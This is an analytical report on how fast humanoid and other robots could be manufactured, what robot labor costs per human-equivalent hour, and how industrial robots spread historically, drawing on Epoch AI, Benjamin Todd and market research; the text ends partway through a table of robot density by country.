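Even if robots could do most physical work tomorrow, manufacturers would need years to build enough of them. Estimates of how many humanoids the world could produce annually within a few years of such a breakthrough range from about ten million to a billion. Building one robot for each of the 53 million manual jobs in the United States would take more than five years at the lowest rate and less than three weeks at the highest.

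### Production in 2025

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates world production of five types of robots in 2025. The doubling times in the table are for yearly production and come from the trend between 2022 and 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
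| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because doubling output is much easier from a few hundred robots than from 500,000, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Quadrupeds are probably a better guide to how production grows when a new kind of robot is useful. Customers buy them for inspection and security work, and Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, selling basic models for about $1,600.

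Factories were already buying robotic arms in large numbers in the 1990s. The market then matured, and sales leveled off for years until China's manufacturing boom raised sales again in the 2010s.

### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Market researchers agree that humanoid robot shipments are growing very fast, but their counts differ. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*), Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000. Chinese industry bodies gave higher figures. One claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and another claimed over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

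Counts of humanoid robots differ even for single companies, possibly because researchers disagree about whether a two-armed robot on wheels is a humanoid. Estimates for Unitree, the second-largest maker, range from about 5,000 to more than 7,000.

The most recent figures are Counterpoint's, which put humanoid robot shipments at 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 for 2026 so far (东方财富网, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Counterpoint's figure for 2025. Shipments would then be doubling every seven months or slightly less, only a little slower than the trend that Denain and Rivière distrusted.

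Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, and Chinese customers bought about 78%, according to IDC figures reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). The largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai, had built a total of 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). American makers such as Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025.

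China leads partly because the parts are made nearby. More than half of the hundred key suppliers of components such as gearboxes, motors and 3D cameras are Chinese, according to *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). The main exception is computing. The Berlin think tank MERICS found that the Chinese industry still depends on Nvidia's chips and software, so export controls could slow it. MERICS's *Embodied AI* describes the rest of the hardware supply chain as rapidly moving to Chinese firms.

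### Who buys humanoids

Few of these robots do physical labor. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and recording training data. About 19% went to customer service and guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. Manufacturers worldwide produce that many robotic arms in less than three days.

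IDC similarly found that 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers, down from 83.8% a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The figures may differ because "commercial" could include robots that companies rent out to dance at events. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that deal with the public in parks and shops.

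Current demand for humanoids is weak evidence about demand for robot workers. A theme park may want only two, however good they are, but a warehouse company might order thousands if each cost less than an employee.

### What happens when demand surges

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work, so that manufacturers had almost unlimited orders and money. They look for cases where war produced a similar surge in demand, and compare how fast yearly output grew before and after the surge.

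| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |
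| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

They take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 as typical of the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber and drones. They then apply it to an example in which humanoid production reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, with a doubling time of nine months, and demand surges at that point. Doubling every nine months means growing 2.5-fold a year. The speed-up raises this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, so three years later yearly output would be between

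200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million.

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million.

The upper figure requires humanoid production to grow faster than anything in the table three years in a row. It comes from multiplying the speed-up for fighter planes, whose production had been growing by 25% a year, by the growth rate of an industry that was already growing by 150%. Wartime governments could also order car companies to build tanks, which no government is likely to do for robots in peacetime. However, a robot that could replace a worker would be worth far more to its buyers than artillery shells are, so manufacturers would have stronger reasons to expand.

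### How long factories take to build

New orders can't raise output much until new factories open. Tesla's plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China when money isn't a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but refitting an existing car factory takes six to ten months. Ford converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

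One estimate of the floor space needed to make ten million robots a year is based on RoboFab, the factory where Agility Robotics makes its humanoids. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet, and the company aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. If it reached 60% of this target, it would produce about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, ten million robots a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers and running them between 40,000 and 120,000, most of whom would need no advanced skills.

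Agility's RoboFab factory currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the calculation assumes far more output per square foot than Agility has achieved. The assumption is still reasonable, because car factories produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, and a car is much bigger than a robot.

### The shortage of reducers

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers are the parts most likely to run short. They are precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong motion. A humanoid needs one at every major joint, or 20 to 40 in total, and different joints need different types.

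| Type of reducer | Typical use | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Three million planetary reducers a year, at six per humanoid, would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. The practical limit is lower because other machines also use these reducers. If reducers were plentiful, torque sensors and joint-position sensors would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year. The next limit would be a type of precision screw, at 1.5 million.

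At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, Elon Musk said a million Optimus robots would need 14 million strain wave reducers, six times what the world now makes, according to 量子位. This implies a world output of about 2.3 million a year, which is a fifth of Denain and Rivière's figure and enough for about 167,000 Optimus robots. Musk may have counted only reducers that meet Tesla's standards. Public data on these parts is scarce, so any estimate of the limit could be several times too high or too low.

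More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a fairly simple humanoid, while the current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors with their gears) in each hand. If other companies chose similar hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers, many of them so small that existing suppliers may not be equipped to make them. But warehouses and light manufacturing would probably be the first big customers, and much of their work doesn't require such hands.

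Makers of reducers can expand production because they work to tolerances of micrometers, rather than the nanometers of computer chips, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting low profits, as they did in solar panels and batteries. Denain and Rivière expect present plans to double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

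### Epoch's estimate for 2030

If demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full production before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by then. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time. Making more than 15 million a year would take unusual luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

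The estimate doesn't cover whether robots will be good enough by the end of 2027 to cause such a surge. It also assumes that ordinary engineers and workers do everything, though robots that help build other robots could shorten the later stages.

Production of other types of robot could grow faster. Quadrupeds are simpler and start from a larger base, so Denain and Rivière's central estimate for them is 8 to 15 million a year. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting any hard limit, partly because small workshops can assemble drones. Ukraine's drone industry started that way and now makes more than two million small piloted drones a year.

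### A billion robots a year from car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, arrives at a far higher figure. Todd, who co-founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, starts from the total weight of the cars that the world already makes. Car companies produce about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted factories were half as efficient at making robots, weight for weight, they could produce

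0.5 × 135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year,

which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, because car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War.

He offers this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know about manufacturing to correct it. He also says the process could take much longer without the car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. At 30% a year, a rate many large companies have sustained, it would take about 44 years.

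Selling a billion robots a year would require a low price, and Todd expects one because of the learning curve, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Workers get faster, engineers simplify the design, and suppliers invest in better machines. If the cost starts at C₀ and falls by a fraction r with each doubling, then after n doublings it is

C = C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ.

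The cost of solar power fell by about 20% with each doubling of production, and in other industries the fall has ranged from 5% to 40%. Todd assumes 20% for humanoids, starting from a cost of $100,000 each. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, and 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11, so the cost would fall to about $11,000, close to the cost of making a car. He thinks another tenfold fall is possible because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, but he doubles the result to allow for parts that are hard to make, which gives about $2,000.

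The result depends heavily on the learning rate, r. After the same ten doublings, a $100,000 robot would cost about $60,000 at a rate of 5% and about $600 at 40%. Recent prices suggest a rate near the low end. IDC found that the average humanoid price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year in which half-yearly shipments grew 5.3-fold, or 2.4 doublings. That is a fall of about 8% per doubling. This estimate is rough because it uses prices instead of costs and shipments instead of cumulative production, and the mix of large and small robots may have changed. At 8%, ten more doublings would bring the average price to about $13,000.

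The argument from materials looks even weaker. 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) reports that the cost of making an Optimus is only now approaching the cost Tesla expects for the Cybercab, its two-seat driverless car, which weighs many times as much. Most of a robot is motors, gears and sensors, which cost far more per kilogram than a car's body.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Todd that five years seemed about right for reaching production of a billion humanoid robots a year, even without help from advanced AI, if countries treated humanoids as they treated weapons in the Second World War. He recalled that production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that reaching a billion robots a year would take about one year if superintelligent AI were in charge.

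His own comparison with aircraft supports a much lower figure. To go from 10,000 to a billion in five years, production would have to grow tenfold every year. If humanoid production instead followed the pattern he described for aircraft, with two years of tenfold growth and then three of doubling, it would reach 10,000 × 10² × 2³, or 8 million a year, which is in the middle of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. Todd replied that five years of tenfold annual growth was a lot, and more than the wartime manufacturers had managed.

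Other readers pointed out that people would still want cars. Todd replied that converting half the factories would still yield about half a billion robots, a difference that hardly matters in an estimate this rough. Another objection, that the batteries would take ten times the world's present lithium production, seems too pessimistic. A humanoid that uses 0.3 kilowatts and runs for four hours needs a 1.2 kilowatt-hour battery. A billion of these batteries would total 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours, about 60% of the two billion that Denain and Rivière say the world already makes each year.

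### Why the estimates differ a hundredfold

Both estimates assume enormous demand, and neither relies on advanced AI to speed up production. They differ mainly in what they treat as scarce. Todd's calculation treats a kilogram of car door and a kilogram of precision gearbox as equally easy to make. A billion humanoids built to Denain and Rivière's parts list would need six billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current output, and a car factory's presses and paint shops can't cut precision gears. Musk said that Tesla had to design most Optimus parts from scratch because no supplier sold them, and that mass production was 10 to 100 times harder than designing the prototype.

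The rest of the difference arises because Todd allows five years, while Denain and Rivière allow three and assume construction takes up most of the first. If production could keep growing 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year, two more years would multiply it by 12 to 30, turning 5 to 10 million robots into 60 to 300 million. But no industry in Denain and Rivière's table grew that fast from such a large base.

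For the first three years after a breakthrough, Denain and Rivière's estimate is the better guide, because robots can't be assembled until their gear reducers are made. Todd's figure is more useful as evidence that materials and factory space wouldn't limit production to ten million robots. If reducer output tripled every year, it would grow 2,000-fold in about seven years.

### Forecasts and outcomes

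Forecasters have recently underestimated how many humanoids companies would sell. In April 2026, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese output would grow by up to 94% that year. But world shipments, nearly all of them Chinese, grew by about 270% to 430% in the first half of the year, depending on the estimate. Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that in June Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 sales in China from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000.

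Forecasts for 2030 are rising too. In April, IDC (2026) predicted that companies would ship 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and by the end of September it expected more than 750,000. Smart Analytics Global predicts 500,000. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone. That figure leaves out prototypes and robots that companies build for their own use (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). The research firm Omdia thinks yearly shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026).

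In these forecasts, growth slows. Going from about 50,000 in 2026 to 750,000 in 2030 means doubling about once a year, compared with once every six or seven months now. The forecasts are also below the 1.5 to 3 million that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge in demand. The forecasters evidently don't expect humanoids to become good general workers before the end of the decade.

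Predictions of what humanoids will do may prove less cautious than predictions of how many will be installed. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that total installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, which now looks easy to achieve. It also forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of that year's robots, but manufacturing and logistics took 18% in the first half of 2026.

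Tesla's targets are far above its output. It is starting up a line at its car factory in Fremont, California, with a planned capacity of a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, and it plans ten million a year in Texas. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week*, makes clear that the weekly figure is a goal, although some headlines have presented it as achieved. Tiarsmith reports that output in September was several hundred a week. In October, Schurman (2026), in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*, reported a nearer-term target of 1,000 a week.

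The dates have also slipped. Musk now expects production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of that year. If Tesla was making 500 robots a week in September 2026 and doubled its output every six months, it would reach 20,000 a week around the middle of 2029. By then it would also need a faster way to make hands. The Information reported that Tesla's workers still assemble more than 100 screws and other small parts in each hand, which would mean over four million parts a week at 20,000 robots a week.

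## When a robot becomes cheaper than a worker

Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker depends on its purchase price, how fast it works, how long it lasts and how often somebody has to help it. The last three factors can make a $30,000 robot cost less than a quarter as much as a $30-an-hour worker, or five times as much.

### The cost of an hour's work

The cost of a human-equivalent hour, meaning the work one person does in an hour, is

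C = (P/L + m + e + w/n) / s.

P is the robot's purchase price, and L is the number of hours it runs before it wears out. Maintenance costs m per hour, and energy costs e per hour. A supervisor earns w per hour and looks after n robots. The robot's speed relative to a person's is s. The part in parentheses is the cost of running the robot for an hour, and dividing it by s gives the cost of having the robot do the work a person does in an hour.

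Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts 12,000 hours, needs $1 of maintenance and $0.08 of electricity an hour, shares a $30-an-hour supervisor with nine other robots, and works at 40% of human speed. Then

C = (2.50 + 1.00 + 0.08 + 3.00) / 0.4 = 6.58 / 0.4 ≈ $16.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $16 |
| The robot is free | $10 |
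| The robot costs $100,000 | $31 |
| The robot works at full human speed | $7 |
| The robot works at a tenth of human speed | $66 |
| One supervisor looks after 100 robots | $10 |
| One supervisor looks after two robots | $46 |
| The robot wears out after 500 hours | $160 |

Electricity hardly matters, since doubling its price adds only 20 cents. An employer would save more by doubling this robot's speed than by getting the robot free, because every other cost would be spread over twice as much work. But extra speed saves nothing if another machine in the process is slower. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* describes an Agility Robotics Digit humanoid that loads parts into an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean them.

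Supervision can cancel the savings from using robots. Two robots at 40% speed do 80% of one worker's job, so their supervisor would get more done by doing the work alone. If supervisors and workers earn the same, robots can save money only when n × s, the number of robots per supervisor times their speed relative to a worker, is greater than 1, however cheap the robots are. A supervisor with ten robots has six minutes an hour for each. If every failure takes five minutes to fix, the supervisor can keep up only if each robot fails no more than about once an hour.

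A robot that lasts only 500 hours, or 25 days at 20 hours a day, costs $60 in purchase price for each hour it runs. Whole robots should last much longer, but their hands may not. The consultancy Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) puts the life of advanced robotic hands at less than a year in volume applications. If a pair cost $5,000 and lasted 2,000 hours, replacing the hands would cost $2.50 per running hour, as much as the entire robot in the example.

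The formula leaves out integration, the one-time cost of fitting robots into a workplace, because that cost depends more on the site than on the robot. The robot in the example does 4,800 human-equivalent hours of work over its life. If adapting a site costs $100,000, integration adds about $21 to the cost of each of those hours if the site has one robot, and about $1 if it has 20.

### Current prices and leases

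The most expensive humanoid in the table costs about 40 times as much as the cheapest. The Unitree prices come from *Humanoid Robot Butlers Enter Consumer Market With Varied Pricing*, those for the home robot NEO from Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026), and Digit's from Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). According to 快科技's *成本3万美元顶一辆车 特斯拉人形机器人擎天柱预计明年交付* (2026), Elon Musk gave the Optimus figures at an investment conference in November and said that Tesla may lease the robot instead of selling it.

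| Robot | Purchase | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | $4,900 | |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 to $16,000 | |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | $499 a month, for at least six months |
| Tesla Optimus (not yet on sale) | Initial cost about $30,000, later about $20,000 | Possible |
| Agility Digit v5 | $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance | $8,500 a month, plus $25,000 for deployment |

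The low prices of the cheapest humanoid robots are poor evidence that robot labor is cheap. J.P. Morgan Private Bank considers humanoids priced between $5,000 and $10,000 impressive in controlled demonstrations, but finds their dexterity, battery life and autonomy quite limited elsewhere. McKinsey estimates that today's prototypes cost $150,000 to $500,000 each to make, and thinks this must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before humanoids can compete with people across mainstream industries.

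Daily rental prices are even less useful for estimating labor costs. AgiBot rents humanoids in 17 markets from 899 euros a day, according to BGR's *Agibot Launches Humanoid Robot Rental Program (And The Price Might Surprise You)* (2026). That is about 112 euros an hour for an eight-hour day. PYMNTS's *Consumers Won’t Buy Robots. They’ll Rent Them* explains that customers rent such robots for galas, trade shows and promotions, where they are paying for the novelty.

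Most households can't keep a home robot busy. If NEO replaced one hour of chores a day, its $499 monthly fee would come to almost $17 an hour, even if it were as fast as a person and never needed help. Chinese rentals may be cheaper. One maker interviewed for China Economic Net's *Renting robots, by the month* (2026) charges 3,000 yuan a month, or about $446, for a household robot that costs more than 20,000 yuan to build. The maker would need about seven months of rent to recover that cost.

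### What Digit's contracts show

Agility's filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026 contains the most detailed public terms for a working humanoid. In *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, Rojas (2026) calculates that leasing a Digit costs about $51 an hour if it works one 40-hour shift a week. If it works two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week, the cost falls to about $17. Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits, and a leased robot costs less than that only if it runs at least 68 hours a week. Buying one is cheaper. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Chaddha and Minevich (2026) put the cost at about $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two.

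In *Agility Robotics*, a venture investor's analysis of the filing, Sankar (2026) estimates that warehouse labor costs only $24 to $28 an hour. At that rate, a leased Digit would have to run 300 to 350 hours a month, or roughly two shifts, to break even. Many sites could not guarantee that much work, particularly outside their busy season.

All these calculations assume that Digit gets as much done in an hour as a person (s = 1). Agility hasn't published how many containers Digit moves per hour. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If that were true of Digit, a leased one would have to run about 135 hours a week to compete with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour. The new model's target is 20 hours a day, or 140 hours a week, so it would break even only if it worked nearly all of those hours.

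Agility has also made ambitious claims about payback, the time a robot takes to earn back its price. The Robot Report quoted an Agility executive in 2024 as aiming for payback in less than two years when the robot replaces labor that costs $30 an hour. At the prices in the filing, a buyer would have to run Digit about 94 hours a week at human speed to reach that.

Few customers have yet paid these prices. Sankar found only one completed sale with a stated price in the filing, of five robots at $210,000 each to an investor in Agility. The company's largest order, for 1,000 leased robots, is worth about $100,000 per robot per year, but the customer receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service, so the effective price is lower. Agility's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from robot sales, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment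 Ledger* (2026).

The prices could fall a long way. Sankar calculates that building, installing and servicing a Digit for five years costs Agility about $240,000, compared with $535,000 in lease revenue. Agility hopes to cut the building cost from $150,000 to $30,000 once it makes 10,000 robots a year. The five-year cost would then be $120,000, or just under $4 an hour if the robot works two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week. That excludes research, overheads and profit.

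That schedule adds up to more than 31,000 hours in five years. Agility's target life for Digit is at least 20,000 hours, according to the website Live in the Future. Sankar suspects some older robots have already failed to last five years, because in 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off its equipment, most of which was deployed robots.

### Why published estimates differ so much

Published estimates of what a humanoid costs per hour run from under $1 to more than $35.

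| Estimate | Cost per hour | Main assumption or omission |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Under $1, eventually | A $10,000 robot works nonstop for three years without supervision |
| Roland Berger | $2 | Leaves out the purchase or lease |
| Morgan Stanley | $5 | One humanoid does the work of two people |
| JPMorgan | $10 to $12 | Doubles if each worker's job takes two humanoids |
| Early industrial deployments | Over $35 | Robots are often idle and need much supervision |

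Todd's hardware cost is $10,000 divided by about 26,000 hours, or about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price per year doubles that, and electricity adds $0.03. He allows up to $10 an hour at first for running the AI model but expects this to fall threefold every year, to about one cent after six years. In the worked example, computing at $10 an hour would raise the cost of a human-equivalent hour from $16 to $41. His figure is therefore a reasonable guess for a mature industry but a poor one for the first few years.

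Roland Berger pairs its figure of $2 an hour with a projected price of $20,000 to $30,000 per robot. Spread over 12,000 hours, the purchase would add $1.67 to $2.50 an hour, roughly doubling the total. The robot would still be very cheap if it worked as fast as a person and needed no help.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks, but he leaves out running costs and assumes that the robot works nonstop at full human speed. In the worked example, the robot produces $12 worth of labor an hour and costs $4.08 an hour in maintenance, energy and supervision, so it pays for itself after about 3,800 hours. That takes five months of nonstop work, or 22 months at 40 hours a week. Binder has good reason to leave out supervision, because he is describing a world in which AI can already do any remote job. His assumption of nonstop work is harder to defend for existing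 workplaces, because many of them close at night.

Estimates of robots' productivity may differ partly because some count output per hour and others output per week. OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans* reports that Morgan Stanley assumes this two-to-one ratio, while Musk expects Optimus to be five times as productive as an ordinary worker. A robot that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so if Musk means output per week, Optimus might need to work only slightly faster than a person. Using a weekly figure for s in the formula while also spreading the purchase price over round-the-clock hours counts the long hours twice.

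### Specialized machines

A general-purpose robot has to be cheaper than other machines as well as people. In *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, McCormick and Beard (2026) argue that a humanoid is overbuilt for a job that repeats one task in one place. They estimate that legs make up about half its cost. Beard runs Standard Bots, which sells robot arms, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But some former Tesla engineers also told the Wall Street Journal that robots shaped for the task would do most factory jobs better.

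His example is taking cows' temperatures, which a customer asked his company to automate. The job takes about a minute per cow and requires a flexible gripper and a camera to monitor the cow's face for signs that the thermometer is going in too fast. Legs wouldn't help with the job, and a robot that had them could slip.

Live in the Future compares a Digit-like humanoid, at about $0.53 per container moved, with a purpose-built warehouse picker, at $0.035 per item. The comparison favors the picker too much because it assumes the picker works nonstop while the humanoid works only two shifts. Picking an item is also a different task from moving a container. With equal hours, the picker would cost about $0.08 per item, still far less than the humanoid's cost per container.

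General-purpose robots have the advantage when there is too little work to justify the cost of setting up a specialized machine. Conventional robot arms take weeks to integrate, and specialists charge again to reprogram them whenever the task changes. If a specialized machine costs F dollars more to set up than a general-purpose robot but saves d dollars per hour of work, it pays off after F/d hours. With F at $100,000 and d at $10, that is 10,000 hours. A factory that does the task around the clock would reach that total in 14 months, while a workshop that does it for five hours a week would need 38 years.

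Specialized machines should therefore keep most high-volume work, leaving general-purpose robots the very large number of small and changing tasks. Those tasks also require the most transfer of skills to new situations, which robots do worst. Beard is betting on a compromise, an ordinary robot arm that staff can teach a new task in a few hours. If such arms become good enough, they could take over much of the factory work that humanoid makers are counting on.

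### Why parity does not settle adoption

Much automation that is technically possible isn't worth paying for. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues estimated what it would cost US firms to automate tasks that computer vision could do, such as checking products for defects. Tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for this work were worth automating at the time, mainly because of high upfront costs. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A perfect system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. The study covers vision systems at 2024 prices, so the 23% figure doesn't apply to robots, but small firms would likewise struggle to recover the cost of integrating them.

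Leasing spares a small firm the purchase price, but someone still has to finance the robot. At its launch costs, Agility would need $150 million to build 1,000 robots for lease, and Sankar estimates that each would take about 21 months to earn back its build cost.

Robots will reach cost parity much later where wages are low. If workers and supervisors both cost $4 an hour, the robot in the worked example would cost about $10 per human-equivalent hour and would have to work at full human speed to break even. A factory owner in a poor country could have no reason to buy a robot that had already replaced many American workers, unless foreign competitors with robots began to undercut the factory's prices.

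The formula also omits the cost of accidents. Roland Berger notes that it is still unclear who is responsible when an AI-controlled robot causes physical harm, and that no established safety certification covers humanoids. Insurers also have little experience from which to estimate the risk. Agility's robots have worked about 65,000 hours for customers. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, the true injury rate could be as high as one in 22,000 hours. At $1 million per injury, that rate would add $46 to the cost of each hour of work. The real figure is probably far lower, but showing that will take many more hours of operation.

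If AI automates office work first, displaced office workers may compete for manual jobs and push down the wages that robots have to beat. If the cost of a warehouse worker fell from $30.50 to $20 an hour, a leased Digit would have to run 103 hours a week to compete, up from 68. The effect should be strongest in jobs that need little training, since an accountant can start packing boxes much sooner than qualify as an electrician.

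Binder also expects upward pressure on some wages. He thinks that once AI can do the cognitive work, investors will rush to build robots and automated factories and will outbid everyone else for construction workers. More people may also work in factories while the boom lasts. With higher wages in those jobs, robots would reach cost parity with workers sooner in the industries that make robots.

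## How long earlier machines took to spread

General-purpose robots do not exist yet, so estimates of how quickly employers would adopt them are usually based on how quickly employers adopted earlier machines. Industrial robots have the longest record of any type of robot, and their use has mostly grown slowly.

### Industrial robots since 1961

The first industrial robot, a hydraulic arm called Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors factory in New Jersey, where it lifted hot pieces of metal out of a die-casting machine. Assembly's *Global automotive industry employs one million robots* reports that Chrysler, Ford and Fiat soon bought robots too, for jobs such as spot welding. The business still grew slowly. According to *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*, the manufacturer began full-scale production only in 1966 and made its first profit in 1975.

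The table shows what happened later, with figures from UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), *World Robotics 2013 Industrial Robots* (2013), Müller (2025) in *World Robotics 2025*, and *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body.

| Year | Installed worldwide | Installed in China | In use worldwide |
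|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 95,000 | 3,500 | 848,000 |
| 2012 | 159,000 | 23,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2024 | 542,000 | 295,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | 600,000 | 354,000 | 5.0 million |

Growth nearly stopped for some years around 2000. Japan had more than 40% of the world's robots in 2004, but its working stock had begun to shrink in 1998 and was smaller in 2012 than in 2004. Part of that decline came from a change in counting, because Japan included simpler machines until 2000. But North American sales fell too, from 13,000 robots in 2000 to just under 10,000 in each of the next two years. The world's stock shrank for the first time in the 2009 recession, by about 1%.

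The car industry had been the main customer, and in the richest countries it had already bought most of the robots it could use. Japanese car factories had almost 1,600 robots per 10,000 workers in 2004 and about the same number in 2012. Few other industries had followed; scripted robots suited car factories much better than most other workplaces. In 2012, the US car industry had 1,091 robots per 10,000 workers, while the rest of US manufacturing had 76.

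China contributed three-quarters of the increase in yearly robot installations between 2012 and 2025, while installations in the rest of the world grew by less than 5% a year. The number of working robots in China grew roughly 33% a year, from about 7,000 at the end of 2004 to just over two million at the end of 2024. The true rate may be slightly lower, since the early counts probably missed some Chinese-made robots.

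Robot sales to China grew by about 25% a year from 2005 to 2012, and China became the largest market in 2013. The surge therefore began before the national robotics strategy that the IFR's president credits for it, which started ten years ago, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The strategy may have done more for Chinese robot manufacturers, whose share of their home market rose from about 28% to 57% over a decade, as The Robot Report noted, before slipping to 55% in 2025.

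New robots have become less concentrated in the car and electronics industries, whose combined share fell from 60% in 2012 to 47% in 2024. In 2024 the electronics industry installed slightly more than the car industry, and the food industry still installed only 4%.

### Robots per worker

The IFR compares countries by robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the figures the IFR published in November 2026.

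| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 873 |
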